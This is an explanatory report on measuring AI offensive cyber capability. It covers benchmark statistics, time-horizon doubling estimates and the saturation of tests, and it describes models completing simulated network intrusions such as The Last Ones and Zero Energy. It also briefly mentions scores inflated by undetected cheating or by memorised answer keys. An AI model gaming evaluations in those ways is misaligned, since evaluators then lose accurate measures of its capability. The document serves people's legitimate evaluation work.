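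Models can be compared only over the range of token budgets for which the oldest model has data. In one of the AI Security Institute's charts of progress through a cyber range, three models from late 2025 have 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens and five up to 100 million. Two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, have ten attempts, all of which stop at 10 million tokens, so readers can compare all five models only up to that point.

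There is no such shortcut for scaffolds. When testers adopt a new scaffold, they have to run some models with both the old and the new one to measure how much the scores change. Epoch AI's figures of 11 and 15 points suggest that a correction measured on one model won't be right for another. Developers may also have withdrawn some of the older closed models before testers can rerun them. It is safer to keep using the simple scaffold for one continuous series and publish best-effort results separately. Epoch AI similarly recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and the leading commercial agents for judging the frontier.

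Best-effort work also needs rules, or testers will fit the scaffold to the questions. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for a proper baseline, a pilot study and a record of what failed as well as what worked. The international network suggests trying out ideas on two to five tasks, tuning on 70 to 80% of the set and keeping 20 to 30% unseen for the final score. That split would leave only 19 to 29 of AISI's 96 narrow cyber tasks for the final score, too few for a precise result. The network calls these proportions a rule of thumb, since a large test needs a smaller share for tuning.

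Even then, the result is a lower limit on what the model can do. The AI Security Institute says it often can't retrain the models it tests, doesn't use as much computing power as it could, and doesn't always build a special scaffold.

### The same tasks and the right dates

Test suites grow, and older models may never have attempted the newer tasks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI used 70 of its 96 narrow cyber tasks in its July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models so that it could make historical comparisons. The 70 consist of 18 tasks for technical non-experts, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts.

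For example, a model that solved 60% of those 70 tasks but only 20% of the other 26 would score 49% on the full suite. Comparing that with an older model's score on the 70 tasks would understate the newer model's performance by 11 points. But using only the 70 tasks leaves out whatever the later tasks were meant to add. To check whether this mattered, AISI also tested models on all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

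A less visible problem is plotting scores at the wrong date. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute placed each model at the date of its first release, but for some models released before 2025 it had tested a later checkpoint. Suppose a model scored 20% when it came out in January 2024, an improved checkpoint later scored 30%, and a new model scored 50% in January 2025. The real rise over the year was 30 points, but a chart that places the 30% score in January 2024 would show a rise of only 20 points. The institute acknowledges that it may have underestimated the pace of improvement for this reason.

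A chart overstates the pace of recent progress if it gives a newer checkpoint of a model an older one's date. AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. The earlier one failed to complete a cyber range called Cooling Tower, while the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Both had the same name, so a chart that used the earlier date for both would show the ability arriving too early. Testers can avoid this error by dating each checkpoint separately.

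### How much error to expect

Even with an identical setup, scores vary by chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, draws on 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified and reports that a score based on one attempt per task could vary by 2.2 to 6 points, depending on the run. An apparent improvement of 2 or 3 points may therefore be noise.

AISI normally makes ten attempts per task in its trends report. It first works out a success rate for each task, so that three successes in ten attempts become 0.3. It then takes the standard deviation of these rates, which measures how widely they are spread, and divides it by the square root of the number of tasks:

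standard error = standard deviation of task success rates ÷ √(number of tasks)

Models usually solve some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, so a standard deviation of 0.4 is a reasonable assumption. The standard error is then 0.4 ÷ √70, or about 5 percentage points, on 70 tasks, and 0.4 ÷ √8, or about 14 points, on the 8 expert tasks. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so a score of 50% on the expert tasks would have an interval from about 22% to 78%.

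The difference between two models' scores is subject to the error in both. If the errors are independent and equal, the standard error of the difference is 1.41 times that of a single score. To be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, the difference must be almost twice its standard error, or about 13 points on 70 tasks and 39 points on 8. A real gap of exactly the threshold size would be detected only half the time. To be detected 80% of the time, the real gap would have to be about 19 points on 70 tasks and 56 on 8.

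Testers can do better by comparing the models task by task, since the same tasks are usually hard for both. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes the method, in which testers subtract one model's result from the other's on each task, then apply the same formula to the differences. The gain depends on the correlation between the two sets of results, which is taken to be 0.7 in the table.

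| Illustrative figures, in percentage points | 70 tasks | 8 expert tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one score | 5 | 14 |
| Smallest significant difference, treating the scores as independent | 13 | 39 |
| Smallest significant difference, comparing task by task | 7 | 21 |
| Smallest significant difference on these exact tasks only | 3 | 10 |

The last row is for testers who only want to know how well a model does on these particular tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from how well the model would do on the wider range of tasks they represent. AISI's formula suits the wider question, because it allows for the chance that a different set of tasks would have been easier or harder. For the narrower question it overstates the error, since only luck in individual attempts matters. With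 an average success rate of 50%, that luck contributes only about 1.2 points of error on 70 tasks and 3.5 points on 8 tasks. A clear difference between two models on a given test may therefore not be good evidence that one is better at computer security in general.

For the same reason, extra attempts help less than extra tasks. AISI's July comparison used five attempts per task instead of ten, which on these assumptions raises the standard error on 70 tasks only from 4.8 to 4.9 points. Doubling the tasks would cut it to 3.4. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found the same on a coding benchmark, where no amount of repetition could narrow the confidence intervals by more than 23%. It also warns against pooling attempts. Treating ten attempts at 70 tasks as 700 separate results would give an error of 1.9 points, which is far too small for the wider question and too large for the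 narrower one.

With only eight tasks, the formula breaks down if a model fails every attempt, because the calculated error is then zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods for small tests, including the Wilson interval. If each task is counted once, the Wilson interval for a model that has solved none of the eight runs from 0 to 32%. A model with a real success rate of 20% on such tasks could easily solve none of them and look incapable.

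The large rises in AISI's results remain credible despite these problems. On 25 apprentice tasks, a difference of about 22 points would be significant even if the scores were treated as independent, and the actual rise was over 40 points. Small gaps between neighbouring models, especially on the expert tasks, are not enough to rank them.

### "Best so far" lines

Many of AISI's charts track progress with a stepped line showing the best result so far. Testers put the models in order of release and raise the line only when a model beats all earlier ones. If four models in a row score 20%, 35%, 30% and 50%, the line runs 20%, 35%, 35%, 50%. Keeping the line level when a new model scores lower makes sense for judging what attackers could already have available, since the stronger earlier model usually remains in use.

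A line that plots the best score so far can't fall, so it can't show models getting worse. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, even as average scores rose. A flat stretch may mean that new models were weaker, that they only matched the best score, or that nobody tested one.

Because the line follows the highest score so far, it is also raised by lucky results. Under the same assumptions as before, if five equally capable models each attempt the eight expert tasks ten times, the best of their scores will be about 4 points too high on average. On 70 tasks, the excess is a little over 1 point. The more models AISI tests, the more chances there are for a lucky score, and one that sets the line stays there until another model beats it. A score inflated by a marking error or undetected cheating would stay there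 too. Taking each model's highest score across several settings, as Epoch AI does when combining benchmarks, adds another chance to pick a lucky result.

McFadyen and colleagues tracked the hardest task that any model had solved. To guard against luck, they counted a task only if a model had solved it in at least two of five attempts. When the measure is an average score, testers can do this by running a record-breaking model again and plotting the new result, which wasn't selected for being high.

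## Estimating how fast capability is growing

A line of best scores shows that models have improved, but its slope is a poor measure of how fast. Scores stop at 100%, so the line has to flatten near the top even if models keep improving at the same pace. The scores also don't show whether a rise from 40% to 50% on one test is a bigger step than the same rise on another. In March 2025 METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, published a method that has no ceiling and gives different tests a common unit. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model can complete, based on how long a human expert would need for them. A minister can understand this measure without knowing the test. AISI has adopted the method for computer security.

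### From timed experts to a doubling time

The first step is to find out how long each task takes a person. METR recruited software engineers, who typically made about four attempts at each task, and combined the times of the successful attempts with a geometric mean. For two attempts, this is the square root of the times multiplied together, so one hour and four hours give two hours, where an ordinary average would give two and a half. This reduces the influence of a single slow person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR lacked usable timings for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate for those. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its narrow cyber tasks and uses estimates for the rest.

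Each model then attempts the tasks several times, and testers record every success and failure. For each model they fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula uses the logarithm of time, so going from 10 to 20 minutes counts as the same step as going from 5 to 10 hours.

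The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses a chosen success rate. At 50%, the left side of the formula is zero. At 80% it is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. This gives:

50% horizon = 2^(α ÷ β)

80% horizon = 2^((α − 1.39) ÷ β)

Suppose a model has an α of 3.6 and a β of 0.6, with time in minutes. It succeeds 77% of the time on 16-minute tasks, 50% on 64-minute tasks and 23% on tasks of a little over four hours. Its 50% horizon is 64 minutes and its 80% horizon is 13 minutes, so a horizon means little without its success rate.

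In the last step, testers take the models that set a new record when they came out and fit an exponential curve to their horizons:

horizon = H₀ × 2^(m ÷ D)

H₀ is the horizon at the start of the period, m is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time in months. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12 ÷ D). The calculation uses release dates only at this stage. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the steady exponential growth in METR's chart therefore comes from the data rather than from an assumption in the earlier steps.

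AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the model would complete about four in five cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble AISI's. The 16 minutes is the expert's time, though people often mistake it for the model's. The method ignores how long the model takes. The tasks come with everything a newcomer needs to know. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project could be faster.

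### AISI's estimates

In November 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the 50% and 80% time horizons for cyber tasks were both doubling every 8 months. It published that figure the following month as an upper bound on the doubling time, so growth might have been faster. The 50% horizon had grown from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

By February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. By the time AISI published this estimate in May, it had also tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both were far above the 8-month and 4.7-month trends. AISI didn't estimate a new doubling time from them because it couldn't tell whether they belonged to a new, faster trend or were a break from the old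 one.

With a doubling time of 8 months, task length grows by a factor of about 2.8 in a year, compared with about 5.9 for a doubling time of 4.7 months. Over two years, the factors are 8 and about 34, so the revision matters a great deal for planning.

The 8-month and 4.7-month trends cover different periods and use different human task times, so the gap between them doesn't show that progress nearly doubled in speed over one winter. The first trend starts in early 2023 and the second in late 2024. If growth sped up in late 2024, the first averages slower and faster growth, while the second includes only the faster growth. AISI's December 2025 chart also relied on expert estimates of human times for all tasks, but by May AISI had timed people on more than a third of them. AISI hasn't published how much of the revision came from new models, the later starting point or the new timings.

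The break in spring 2026 is harder to dismiss. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, which is 45 times Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes. That is about 5.5 doublings, which would take 44 months at the slower rate and 26 at the faster one. Mythos Preview reached the limit of the suite about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, completing all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. This comparison is only an illustration, and it exaggerates how fast the frontier moved, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at computer security at its release.

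A fairer check is to work backwards from Mythos Preview's result. At 4.7 months per doubling, horizons grow 2.8 times in seven months. If Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was at least 12 hours, the trend would require the frontier's 80% horizon to have been above four hours in autumn 2025. AISI's 50% figure for mid-2025 was a little over an hour, and an 80% horizon is always shorter than a 50% one. A few months of growth at the old rate would not have closed that gap. The two models therefore did beat the trend, although nobody can say by how much.

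### Why the longest tasks cause the most trouble

A logistic curve gives a precise estimate of a model's horizon only if the model fails enough tasks. When a model succeeds on nearly all of them, its horizon could be anywhere near or beyond the length of the longest tasks. AISI estimates the uncertainty in each horizon by recalculating it 1,000 times on random resamples of the tasks and attempts. For Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the upper ends of the resulting ranges are very high because some resamples contain almost no failures.

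Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more. By the Wilson interval, success on all six is compatible with a true success rate as low as 61% on tasks of that kind, so even a perfect record doesn't strictly establish 80% reliability. As with average scores, more attempts at the same tasks would hardly help.

METR had the same trouble in software. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of its chart, points out that most of the progress in 2025 was on tasks of one to four hours, of which METR had only 14. Their topics were public, so a developer could train on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. METR later enlarged its suite, increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5, lowering its upper limit from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, its central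 estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she didn't take the specific number literally.

### Errors in the human times

Human completion times are also least reliable for long tasks, because paying several experts to spend a day or more on each one is expensive. AISI has only a few timings for its six longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives measured times for just 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

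Errors of this kind can change the horizon without changing the doubling time. If AISI's experts were all twice as fast as typical professionals, correcting for this would double every task's length and every model's horizon. The doubling time would stay the same, because the whole line would move up without changing its slope. The doubling time would change if only the long tasks were wrong. Suppose a 12-hour task really takes six hours. The distance from 16 minutes is then 4.5 doublings instead of 5.5, and if models covered it in 26 months, the doubling time would be 5.8 months instead of 4.7.

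*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty in the human completion times affects METR's results by carrying it through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The analysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers. If METR did, the long tasks would look too short, and the doubling time would also be wrong.

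Random errors can bias the estimates too. METR (2026) suggested in a March research note that noise in the human times pushes up the 50% horizons of the most capable models, and that correcting for it might lower them by about 30%. METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

Human time also may not track how difficult a task is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's tasks was for 26 models. Difficulty rose with human time overall but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of cyber tasks, some of the early growth in AISI's trend required little gain in ability, and the later growth represents a larger gain than the equal steps on the chart suggest.

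### The token limit

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without this limit, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to fit a curve to their results, so it could not measure them. The limit causes enough failures for AISI to include these models in the trend.

But some failures have little to do with skill. Under the token limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks. When AISI removed the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. For the longest tasks, the time horizon therefore partly measures how efficiently a model uses tokens. Because the limit holds back newer models more than older ones, the doubling time would probably be shorter than 4.7 months with a much higher limit.

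Figures from Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, suggest the size of the effect. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of its study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours on cyber tasks with Lyptus's standard budget of two million tokens. When Lyptus reran the failed tasks with ten million tokens, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the rate Lyptus measured. The true effect is likely smaller, because rerunning only the failures gave the model a second chance at those tasks without putting its earlier successes at risk.

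### Leaving out one model at a time

Few models set a new record, so a single unusual one could distort the trend. AISI tested for this by refitting the curve with each model left out in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to 5.3-fold to 7.6-fold growth per year.

This is good evidence that the February 2026 estimate didn't depend on one lucky or badly tested model. It isn't a margin of error, because every refit used the same tasks, human times, token limit and starting date, and a mistake in any of those would have affected all of the results. If the six longest tasks happened to be unusually easy for AI, for example, the doubling time would be too short whichever model AISI left out. The check also excluded Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so it can't show whether growth changed in spring 2026.

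METR's intervals for its own trend also account for the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161. That is about 20% either way, roughly twice the spread in AISI's check, and it still doesn't account for errors in the human completion times.

### Outside estimates

For comparison, AISI calculated a doubling time from METR's software data, using the 80% horizon and models released since late 2024. The result was 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. AISI's two estimates are not fully independent, because software engineering overlaps with computer security and many of the same models appear in both datasets. But METR wrote its own tasks and timed its own experts, so a fault in AISI's suite is unlikely to have produced the whole trend.

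Peters (2025) also applied the method to computer security, using five public benchmarks with tasks ranging from half a second to 25 hours, and found a doubling time of about five months. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of only six minutes, compared with more than an hour in AISI's tests at about the same time. Peters later listed the use of a single attempt per task among the study's limitations. The horizons differed tenfold but grew at broadly similar rates, which fits what the checks on human times showed. Estimates of growth rate carry over from one set of tasks to another much better than estimates of the horizon itself.

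The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus, working with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024. The best models it tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had 50% horizons of about three hours.

METR's most recent estimate is a doubling time of about 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 20 November 2026). Public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In METR's January figures, Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour. Going from one hour to 27 in about 21 months would mean a doubling every 4.4 months, but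 this figure is rough because the tasks changed in between.

| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, late 2025 | Cyber | From early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | From late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Peters, mid-2025 | Cyber | About five years | 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Cyber | From 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
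| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Cyber | From 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | From 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | From 2024 | 2.9 months | 17 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Mostly software | Up to late 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The estimates that start in 2024 or later give doubling times of about 3 to 6 months. This is a wide range, because it corresponds to yearly growth of anywhere from 4 to 17 times.

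Much of the variation comes from where a trend starts and which tasks it uses. In January 2026, METR updated its task suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53. For largely the same models, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for one early version of GPT-4 dropped by 57% and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but anyone who compared the two doubling times without knowing about the update would have mistaken a change in the test for faster progress.

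### Has progress accelerated, or jumped once?

A run of models above the trend can reflect either a one-off jump, where the line moves up and then continues at its old slope, or an acceleration, where the slope gets steeper. The two look the same when the first model above the trend arrives.

A one-time jump and a lasting increase in the growth rate can take a long time to tell apart. Suppose the trend predicts a horizon of one hour and a new model reaches four. If this was a jump and horizons keep doubling every 4.7 months, the best model a year later will have a horizon of about 23 hours. If the doubling time has fallen to 3.6 months, the horizon will be about 40 hours, or 1.7 times as long. But METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12, so one more model measured with that precision couldn't show which had happened. That would take several models and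 a good supply of longer tasks.

The data are now good enough to show both a jump in capability and faster growth from around late 2024 on most of the measures studied. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted results not used in the fit. On three measures, including METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth, a set of unusual programming problems where models get five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best, although there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

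All three measures that sped up depend heavily on programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for correct answers. AISI's cyber tasks also have checkable answers. Progress may be slower on tasks without them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

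Whether capability growth accelerated a second time in 2026 is still disputed. The strongest evidence that it did comes from METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models' scores on AECI, an index that combines benchmark results, had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. If so, progress could keep accelerating, because better models would help build still better ones.

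Outsiders can't check that explanation properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to the opening summary of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew the published chart in several ways and found that a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fit the points well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump followed by a steeper slope.

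In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist offered a different reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company accelerated once, at different times, so the frontier as a whole is not now moving at four times its original rate. On this view, Anthropic may have accelerated simply because large-scale reinforcement learning arrived there a year later than at OpenAI, which would not require AI to be speeding up AI research.

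This is a serious alternative, and METR's time horizons give it some support. The doubling time of 3.6 months from November 2026 is longer than the 2.9 months METR found in January for models released since 2024. The two estimates used different tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove that growth held steady, but a strong second acceleration in 2026 should have shortened the doubling time. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's software data also shortened it only from 4.2 to 4.0 months, although the model was far above the trend in AISI's cyber tests. The break may have been sharper in computer security than in software generally, or METR's tasks, which were also nearing their limit, may have been too easy to show it.

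Measures of the models' underlying training don't resolve the dispute. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models, before any later training, predict a fixed body of its own code. Their errors have fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022–2025, yet neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a similar speedup. Three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens when answering, and that using them better can raise test scores without much change in prediction errors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described the reverse pattern at his company, where reinforcement learning greatly improved capability but barely changed prediction errors.

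In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that AI ability has no proper scale, where one unit always means the same amount of improvement. Whether ability is growing exponentially therefore depends on the measure chosen. He is right about ability in general, but the time horizon supports a narrower claim, that the length of certain tasks models can complete has been doubling every few months and that the doubling got faster around late 2024. That claim has held up across different testers and tasks. A further acceleration in 2026 is plausible but unproven. In computer security, AISI's suite couldn't settle the question because models were too close to the limit of what it could measure.

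### A fitted trend is not a forecast

AISI describes its exponential as an imperfect model of past results, not a prediction or a law. The curve doesn't show why horizons grew, and the same data would fit two explanations with different implications for future growth. If the cause was a rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning, growth could slow once developers can no longer raise that spending as quickly. If models are taking over more of the research, growth could speed up.

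Cotra's forecast shows how quickly a careful extrapolation can fail. In January 2026, the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for the possibility that the recent trend was faster and guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and by early March she considered her forecast much too low.

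The uncertainty also grows the further ahead the forecast goes. Moving from a 12-hour horizon to a 40-hour one, about a week's work, requires 1.7 doublings. That would take 14 months at AISI's original rate, 8 at its revised rate and 6 at METR's latest. Reaching 160 hours, a month's work, would take 30, 18 and 13 months at the same three rates. Officials who use such dates would do better to plan for the whole range than for the middle date, and to recalculate whenever a new model comes in well above or below the trend line.

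Even a correct forecast of the horizon might be a poor guide to work outside the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap is expected, because real research tasks are messier than test tasks and harder to mark. If the ratio stayed constant, the doubling time would be the same. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months of data from one company are not enough to overturn the trend, but they are a reason not to assume that work inside organisations will change as fast as the test results.

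## Replacing tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. AISI's narrow cyber tasks were close to saturated in spring 2026, so they couldn't show whether progress had sped up again. Tests outside computer security have the same problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's new model of September 2026 scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. It also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws.

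### How saturation shows in the data

Models with very different abilities can have almost the same score when they are near the top of a test. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on single-skill tasks in network attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, averaged 94%. But in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra broke into a much harder simulated network in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

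High scores also look more precise than they are. On 100 independent questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, while a score of 98% has one of only 1.4. But testers want to know the model's ability, and near the ceiling a tiny change in score can reflect a large change in ability. The log-odds scale that testers use to fit time horizons, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), allows for this. On that scale the error is:

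standard error = 1 ÷ √(n × p × (1 − p))

Here n is the number of questions and p is the share answered correctly. The result is 0.2 when p is 50% and 0.71 when p is 98%, so the estimate of ability is about 3.6 times less certain at 98%, even though the score itself has a shorter error bar.

When a model scores exactly 100%, the formula can't estimate its ability. The model may be just good enough to solve every task or far better, and the data don't show which. The error bar on its ability therefore has a lower end but no upper end. AISI's time horizons for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had this problem because the models hardly ever failed. Conversely, if a test is so hard that a model fails every task, nobody can tell how far below the required level the model is.

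Some tests saturate below 100% because a few questions are faulty. If two questions in every hundred have a wrong answer key, a model that answers every question correctly will score 98%, and a score of 100% may mean that the model has memorised the key.

One part of a test can also become too easy before the rest. Mythos Preview never failed any of AISI's six longest narrow tasks, but it succeeded only 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI tested two checkpoints of the model that spring, which may explain part of the difference. The remaining difference suggests that the tasks that take people longest aren't always the hardest for a model, and that AISI still had hard tasks after its longest ones had become too easy.

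### Tighter limits, harder tasks or a new kind of test

The easiest way to make an old test harder is to keep the tasks and allow less time or fewer tokens, as AISI does with its limit of 2.5 million tokens, but the test then increasingly measures efficiency. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results under low limits indicate what people with few resources could do, while results under high limits show what a well-funded group could achieve. A government worried about hostile states therefore can't rely on low limits alone.

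Testers can instead write harder tasks of the same kind. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of OpenAI's launch figures, describes a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the rebuilt version. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or the model may have met public accounts of the older ones during training. Either way, the rebuilt test leaves room to measure progress. New flaws appear all the time, so testers can repeat this with little effort, but each edition is a different test, and testers need to link its scores to those from the previous edition.

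Once models have mastered individual skills, testers can check whether the models can combine them. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* argues for testing complete attack scenarios while also writing harder single tasks, since a full operation may take an expert weeks or months of guided effort. AISI had already taken a similar approach with its cyber ranges, whose short history shows that a new kind of test can also become too easy quickly.

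### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, divided into four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack to take control of all of it. AISI set the steps in advance, so testers can count how many a model completes even when it doesn't finish the attack.

AISI estimated in both April and July 2026 that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the range, but the figure doesn't come from timing an expert. If the true figure were 14 hours, the range would be easier than estimated by about half a doubling in completion time, or roughly two months of progress at recent rates. AISI doesn't use the ranges in its time horizon estimates because it had only two of them in spring 2026.

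In April, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and Mythos Preview completed an average of 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. This implies that its other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's average, so most of its improvement came from the three attempts it finished.

| Range | Model | Complete solutions | AISI's report |
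|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | None | April 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
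| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

Ten attempts per model are too few to rank the models of spring 2026 reliably. If two models each had a little under a 50% chance of success on each attempt, their totals would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The evidence that models had crossed a threshold is much stronger, because no model had finished The Last Ones before April and two had done so by May.

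Cooling Tower is a second range, built around industrial control equipment. The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed there only weeks before the newer one succeeded. It got stuck in the part of the range that consists of ordinary office computing, so its failure was no evidence of how it would handle the industrial part, though it was easy to misread as a weakness with industrial systems.

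Neither range had defenders, defensive software or a penalty for setting off alarms. AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not separate the best models or show a trend. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that single-skill security exercises may be approaching saturation, and called for tests with active defenders.

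### Zero Energy

AISI spent about five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy. It represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The network follows many standard defensive practices and runs software that automatically protects each machine.

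The biggest difference from the earlier ranges is that AISI planted no route for the model to find. This makes the test more realistic, but it also makes failures harder to interpret. Testers know that a range with a planted route can be solved, but they couldn't be sure that Zero Energy could be until an attempt succeeded. A long run of failures might only have shown that the network had no way in.

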